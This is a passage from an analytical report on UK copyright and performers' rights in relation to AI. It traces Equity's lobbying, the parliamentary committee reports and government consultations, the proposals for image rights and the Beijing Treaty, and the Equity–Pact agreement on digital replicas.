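Pavis also told MPs in 2024 that studies in the EU showed scrapers ignoring opt-outs, including those that unions had lodged for their members. She thought an opt-out scheme probably broke international treaties too, since these allow exceptions to copyright only in limited cases that do not conflict with the normal sale of the work or unreasonably harm its owner. The treaty argument is weaker, because the EU has to follow the same trade rules and has kept its exception, and because the UK has not ratified the Beijing Treaty, one of those Pavis described as binding on it.

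### From the 2022 proposal to the 2026 retreat

The government's plan of June 2022 went further than the EU's, because it would have allowed mining for any purpose with no opt-out. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property lecturer at Brunel University, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that only a handful of the 88 responses to the consultation had chosen this option, the broadest, and that these came from research libraries and archives, not technology companies. Dan Conway of the Publishers Association told peers that publishers already earned about £335 million a year from data mining licences, which a free exception would undercut.

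The Lords committee agreed with most of this in its January 2023 report, *At risk: our creative future*. It called the proposal misguided and told the government to pause it and assess its effect on the creative industries. If the assessment found harm, the government was to consider alternatives such as the EU's approach. This was closer to what Guadamuz had recommended than to what Fleming wanted.

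Ministers dropped the plan within months. In April 2023 they confirmed they would not pursue a broad exception, and promised a voluntary code of practice on training by that summer. Fleming thanked Julia Lopez, the minister responsible, for meeting Equity about it. But when Tracey Crouch asked whether he was confident the exception would not return, he said "No" and added that it would be foolish to be. The working group on the code then failed to agree.

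In August 2023 the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, in *Connected tech: AI and creative technology*, supported keeping the exception limited to non-commercial research and requiring licences for everything else. In its April 2024 report, *Creator remuneration*, it asked ministers to set a deadline after which they would legislate. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had heard evidence from Fleming, concluded in its final report on AI governance in 2024 that developers would inevitably have to pay a settlement for past infringements and negotiate licences for future use. Equity's influence on these reports is hard to judge because publishers, musicians and photographers were asking for much the same.

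Fleming's warning came true on 17 December 2024, when ministers opened a new consultation in which their preferred option was an exception with an opt-out. Six days earlier, Budd had urged MPs to make the government abandon any opt-out. The alternatives were to leave the law alone, to require licences in all cases, or to allow commercial mining without an opt-out. Of the 10,112 people and organisations that answered online, 88% wanted licences in all cases and 3% wanted the government's option. Many of the responses came from creators and their organisations, so the results do not measure public opinion.

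In April 2025 the Culture, Media and Sport Committee published the report of its inquiry into film and high-end television, to which Budd had given evidence. As he had asked, it recommended that the government abandon its preferred approach and make developers license copyright works before training on them. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron tried unsuccessfully to add transparency duties to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, but the Act passed in 2025 required ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI, with an economic assessment, by March 2026.

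The Lords committee published its own conclusions first, on 6 March 2026. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted ministers to:

- rule out a new commercial exception with an opt-out
- say publicly that developers in the UK should get licences for training
- make developers disclose their training data by law, in enough detail to be useful to rights holders
- explore ways to get licensing money to individual creators, including through collecting societies
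- publish a final decision within 12 months

It also proposed protection against unauthorised digital replicas. Its discussion of training cites BECS, not Equity.

From an actor's point of view, the disclosure and payment proposals matter most. Sinclair had told the committee that a list of every source would be "the largest regulatory disclosure in history", and that developers could offer only a summary. A summary might help a film studio by naming its archive, but a narrator whose voice is somewhere in a large audio collection would need much more detail. The committee recognised that licence fees might not reach individuals, but it asked the government only to explore the problem, so the lead actor with the broad buy-out contract would still have to rely on her union.

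The government laid its report before Parliament on 18 March, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). Ministers gave up their preference for an exception with an opt-out, although Law Gazette described the report as formally abandoning the exception itself. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, also referred to the preference when she welcomed the government's reply in May, in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). The technology industry is still pressing its case, and techUK (2026) disagreed with the committee's recommendations and asked for more clarity on how to encourage data mining.

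The reply, dated 15 May, is the latest government statement found on the subject. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*, it largely repeated the March report. Ministers had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026). For performers, the law remains as it was when Fleming first spoke to the peers in 2022. There is no specific exception for commercial developers, no court has tested whether they need one, and they do not have to tell an actor that they have used her work.

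## Image rights, the Beijing Treaty and collective bargaining

Fleming asked for ratification of the Beijing Treaty, an amendment to the 1988 Act to cover synthesised performances, and an image right. He wanted performers to have rights that companies would have to buy, so that Equity could negotiate the price of a performance instead of Parliament setting it.

### A legal floor for bargaining

In much of continental Europe, performers have a legal right to royalties. Fleming preferred Equity's negotiated agreements because, he said, they paid better and could adapt faster than legislation, but he gave the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee no pay figures. Equity also had an institutional reason to prefer bargaining, since statutory royalties usually go through collecting societies and reach performers whether or not they belong to a union.

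He still wanted a law, which he had described to the peers as "a bit of a kick", to deal with companies that had no habit of negotiating. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that union membership in the traditional performing arts was between 70% and 80%, and that Netflix and Apple had signed agreements because they were used to unions, while games companies were not. He wanted the law to make clear to them that performers had enforceable rights and were owed proportionate payment, without fixing the amount.

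Fleming's floor is closer to a statutory royalty than he made it sound. If a games company agrees that it owes something proportionate but rejects the union's figure, somebody has to decide how much it owes. In music, performers are already entitled to a fair share of the money when broadcasters play their commercially released recordings, and the Copyright Tribunal can set the amount if the parties cannot agree. Fleming's floor would probably need something similar, although the prospect of a tribunal might be enough to get a company to negotiate.

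### Employers, developers and the pause

Aaron Bell asked Fleming in 2023 whether the creative and AI industries could agree a code of practice, as Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had recommended. Fleming thought these were the wrong parties to such an agreement. Equity deals with "engagers", the companies that hire performers, and he wanted rules on what those companies did with AI, whoever had built it. He complained that people kept looking for technological solutions to a social, moral and legal problem.

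Under this approach, a rule that a producer must get an actor's consent before making her say new lines works for any software, including software that nobody has written yet. But the approach does not cover some of Fleming's own examples. Neither a company that builds a windscreen advert out of scraped voices nor whoever scraped the auditions from YouTube hired any performers. Only a right that performers can enforce against people they have no contract with would help in these cases. Image rights therefore matter more to his case than he suggested in 2022, when he ranked them as the least important of the three gaps he saw in the law.

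Greg Clark asked Fleming about the open letter of March 2023 by Elon Musk and others calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Fleming would not say whether they were right, because he did not know the technology's potential. But he knew that his members were losing work and that the games industry was growing without union agreements, and he thought both needed urgent attention. He added later that it was perhaps naive to think anyone could pause technology in a globalised world, and that Britain should instead become the place where performers' rights were safest. This was a reasonable answer for a union official, but it did not address the risks to society that had prompted the letter.

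### What the Beijing Treaty would add

Fleming's claim that performances have no copyright protection is true only in the narrow sense that their protection is called performers' rights rather than copyright. His example, Laurence Olivier's *Hamlet*, is unprotected for a different reason if he meant the 1948 film. Performers' rights in a film last for 50 years after its release, so Olivier's expired at the end of 1998. An actor whose *Hamlet* was filmed and released in 2025 has rights until the end of 2075, unless he signs them away.

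The main gap in performers' protection is that their moral rights cover only the sound of a filmed performance. If an actor's contract lets the producer alter the footage, she has no separate right to object when the producer uses software to replace her tears with a smirk.

The Beijing Treaty would close that gap while allowing ordinary editing and dubbing. Most of the economic rights it requires already exist in UK law. The treaty also lets a country presume that a performer who agrees to be filmed has transferred those economic rights to the producer, so ratification would not necessarily strengthen her position on pay.

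Hayleigh Bosher, the law lecturer who gave evidence to the MPs after Fleming, also recommended implementing the treaty, and not only because of AI. Fleming had called it one of his more achievable requests, but he spoke as though protection against synthesis and a system of image rights would follow from it. The treaty covers performances that people give and the recordings of them. Ratification would not require Parliament to deal with imitations, although it could do so in the same bill.

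### A cloned voice

Suppose an advertising company wants an audiobook narrator's voice for a windscreen advert and she turns it down. The company pays an impressionist to imitate her and trains a voice generator on the impressionist's recordings. The advert sounds like the narrator, but nobody has copied a recording of her. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin of UK Music reminded the MPs of a similar case from long before AI. In the 1980s Bette Midler refused to take part in a Ford advert, and its makers hired a soundalike. Midler sued in the United States and won damages.

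The British narrator could not rely on performers' rights. Bosher told the MPs that copyright does not protect the sound of a voice, and performers' rights cover only performances and recordings. Pavis told the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the gap arose because lawmakers who considered imitation in the 1960s and 1980s expected nothing worse than a tribute act or a lookalike, which a performer might take as a compliment.

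Her next option is passing off, a claim against a business that misleads the public into thinking its goods are connected with someone else. Rihanna won such a claim against Topshop, which had sold a T-shirt with her photograph on it. The narrator would have to prove that the public knew her, that the advert misled people into thinking she was involved, and that this damaged her. Listeners who do not recognise her voice have not been misled, and even if they do recognise it, a clear statement that the voice is artificial might defeat her claim. Bosher called passing off a long, complicated and high-risk form of litigation, and replied "Definitely not" when Kevin Brennan suggested it was no help to "the little guys".

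Data protection law covers information about identifiable living people. If the company had used the narrator's own recordings, she could object to the processing and complain to the Information Commissioner, although the law does not always require consent. The impressionist's recordings are not information about her. She might have a claim if the company sold the voice under her name, but otherwise her argument is weak. Pavis said that data protection law was not designed to protect faces and voices in this way and does not fit well with performers' rights. *Protect Performers*, Equity's petition to the culture secretary on Megaphone UK, describes enforcement as "completely lacking".

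The table compares the soundalike with a clone trained on the narrator's recordings and with the altered film scene described above.

| Legal route | Clone trained on her recordings | Soundalike made without them | Her filmed scene altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing performers' rights | Probably, if the copying was in the UK and she still owns the rights | No | Probably, if she still owns the rights |
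| Passing off | Only if it misleads the public about her involvement | Only if it misleads the public about her involvement | Unlikely, because she did take part |
| Data protection | Yes, for the use of her recordings | Doubtful, unless it carries her name | Possibly |
| Beijing Treaty | Little beyond her existing rights | No | Yes, if the change harms her reputation |
| Equity's 2022 amendment on synthesis | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
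| Image right | Yes | Yes, if it covers imitations of a voice | Yes, unless she agreed to the change |

Most clones are made from real recordings, which gives somebody a claim. John Enser, a copyright lawyer at the firm CMS, said in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) that anyone who used an actor's voice to create a deepfake had probably infringed someone's intellectual property, but that the rights might belong to a film studio. If her publisher held the rights, the narrator could be copied unlawfully and still have to wait for the publisher to sue.

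### Who should own an image right

Budd suggested to the MPs that Britain look at Guernsey, which opened a register of image rights in 2012. People who pay to register get a form of property they can license or sell. A register makes ownership easy to prove, which suits a footballer with sponsors. A narrator who has never thought of her voice as a brand is less likely to register, though the windscreen company is more likely to copy her voice than the footballer's.

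A bigger problem is that performers could sell any new right. Pavis told the MPs not to make it transferable, because distributors, media companies and platforms would acquire it. A performer who needs the job will sign the right over to the producer, as she already does with her performers' rights. Bosher raised the same concern in 2023, when she warned against assuming that image rights should go to the copyright owner.

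Budd also wanted moral rights that performers could not waive. A right that an actor cannot transfer may still be useless if her contract makes her promise never to enforce it. The Beijing Treaty does not prohibit waivers, so the UK could ratify it and give screen actors moral rights that standard contracts then remove. Producers reasonably worry that, under Budd's proposal, one unhappy actor might hold up a finished film over a cut. The treaty's allowance for ordinary editing addresses much of this concern.

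Equity's latest plan divides the right in two. According to Inquisitr, professional performers would have a property right that let them license their likeness for agreed uses and periods, while everyone could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution. Time-limited licences are compatible with Pavis's advice. But owners can normally sell their property, so Parliament would have to bar performers from selling this right outright.

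### Satire, biography and hurried law

The plan covers physical appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Impressionists earn their living by imitating other people's mannerisms, and Equity represents comedians. An actor playing a living prime minister in a drama imitates all four. Limiting the right to digital replicas would protect traditional impressions, but the right would still cover a satirical video or a documentary that digitally recreates a public figure.

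Benjamin Field of Deep Fusion Films told the MPs about using deepfake technology in a documentary on Gerry Anderson, the creator of *Thunderbirds*. He received a lot of abuse after the announcement, but said viewers accepted the technique once they saw its purpose. If an image right lasted after death, a family could use it to block a less flattering film. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, has exceptions for news, documentaries, satire and parody, and a British law would need something similar. But in its open letter to the culture secretary in November 2026, Equity complained about deepfakes of politicians, and the makers of some of those will claim the exception for satire or parody.

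Nick Lynes of the film-dubbing company Flawless told the MPs in 2024 that it was dangerous to legislate too quickly when the technology was changing so fast. He said distributors were already avoiding AI tools with doubtful data, and the unions were powerful enough to influence how companies behaved. Field replied that industry bodies had spent 18 months to two years agreeing their principles and now wanted legislation to back them up.

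Lynes's argument works best for film and television, where distributors are cautious and unions are strong. It does not help a voice actor in a radio advert. Fleming himself accepted in 2022 that Parliament could overengineer the law, and that its answer could be out of date by the time it finished consulting. This was another reason he preferred to give performers a basic right and leave the details to agreements, which the parties can renegotiate every few years.

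### The Pact negotiations

Equity's talks with Pact, the producers' trade body, are the best test so far of whether collective bargaining can regulate AI. Budd told the MPs in December 2024 that the two sides had been negotiating for six months and that both accepted the principles of consent and payment. He said he hoped for new terms in the new year, but it took almost two more years to get an offer.

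In December 2025, Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. Of those who voted, 99.6% said they would, on a turnout of 75.1%, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). The non-binding ballot showed producers what members were prepared to do, but it did not authorise a refusal. A British union has to hold a formal postal ballot before it can lawfully call industrial action, and an actor who refused a scan without one could have breached their contract.

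Equity put Pact's offer to nearly 8,000 members in November 2026 and recommended that they accept it. Producers would need an actor's permission to use her digital replica on each project, rather than the "blanket consent" they might previously have sought (Cedar News, *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'*, 2026). They would pay her when they used the replica and restrict access to it to people with a legitimate business need. They could not use it during a strike if that use required consent. Without this rule, a producer could keep making scenes with scans of striking actors. The offer also raised minimum fees by 9% in television and by 24% on the most expensive films.

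Fleming called these "the best AI provisions in the business" in a statement that Creamer reported. They support his view that a well-organised union can win consent and payment without waiting for Parliament. But Equity failed to get a contractual safeguard on deleting replicas, so a producer may be able to keep an actor's scan after the project ends. The agreement also covers only featured artists and stunt performers, not the scanned extras in the crowd scenes Fleming described.

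The biggest omission is protection against AI training. Equity had sought a requirement for informed consent before anyone used performances to train AI, but it told members that the offer contained no explicit protection. This is awkward for Fleming's theory, because Equity had a legal floor to bargain from and still did not get what it wanted. Actors already have a legal right over the copying of their recordings, though they normally transfer it to the producer. A right that performers could not transfer, as Pavis proposed for likeness, might have put the union in a stronger position.

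In June 2026, Equity members also approved an agreement between the union and the Welsh producers' body TAC for programmes made for the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C, as Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI* reported. The agreement requires producers to get informed consent before they digitally recreate or reuse a performance.

The US union SAG-AFTRA has gone further on performers who are entirely artificial. Its 2026 contract lets the union ask an arbitrator for damages if it and the producers cannot agree on the use of a synthetic performer, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. A contract can help an actor who loses a part to a character that resembles nobody, which an image right would not do.

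The Pact ballot closed at noon on 30 November, and the latest coverage was published before the result. If members accepted the agreement, it will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029, but it will not cover games or most voice work, the areas where Fleming most wanted a law to force companies to negotiate. Budd told the MPs in 2024 that performers in those areas were at greater risk because they lacked collective agreements, and he asked for a separate inquiry into games.

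### The government's position

In March 2026 the Lords committee proposed protection against unauthorised digital replicas, which put it closer than ministers to Equity's position on likeness. The government has acknowledged in a report that UK law gives people no general right to their own image. According to EconoTimes, the government also said that authorised replicas could reduce producers' costs and bring performers income, while unauthorised ones could take work from performers.

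There is less sign of progress on the Beijing Treaty. Ratification would require changes to the 1988 Act, and as of May ministers had no plans to amend it. Ratification therefore looks unlikely soon unless they decide to treat performers' rights separately.

On the day the Pact ballot closed, Equity published an open letter asking Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, for personality rights. The union said more than 5,000 members had signed it. Nandy's department told reporters who asked about the letter that it would look at ways to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation", and promised to open a consultation on digital replicas before the end of the year. A consultation does not commit ministers to legislate, and they abandoned their preferred option after both the 2022 and 2024 consultations on AI training.
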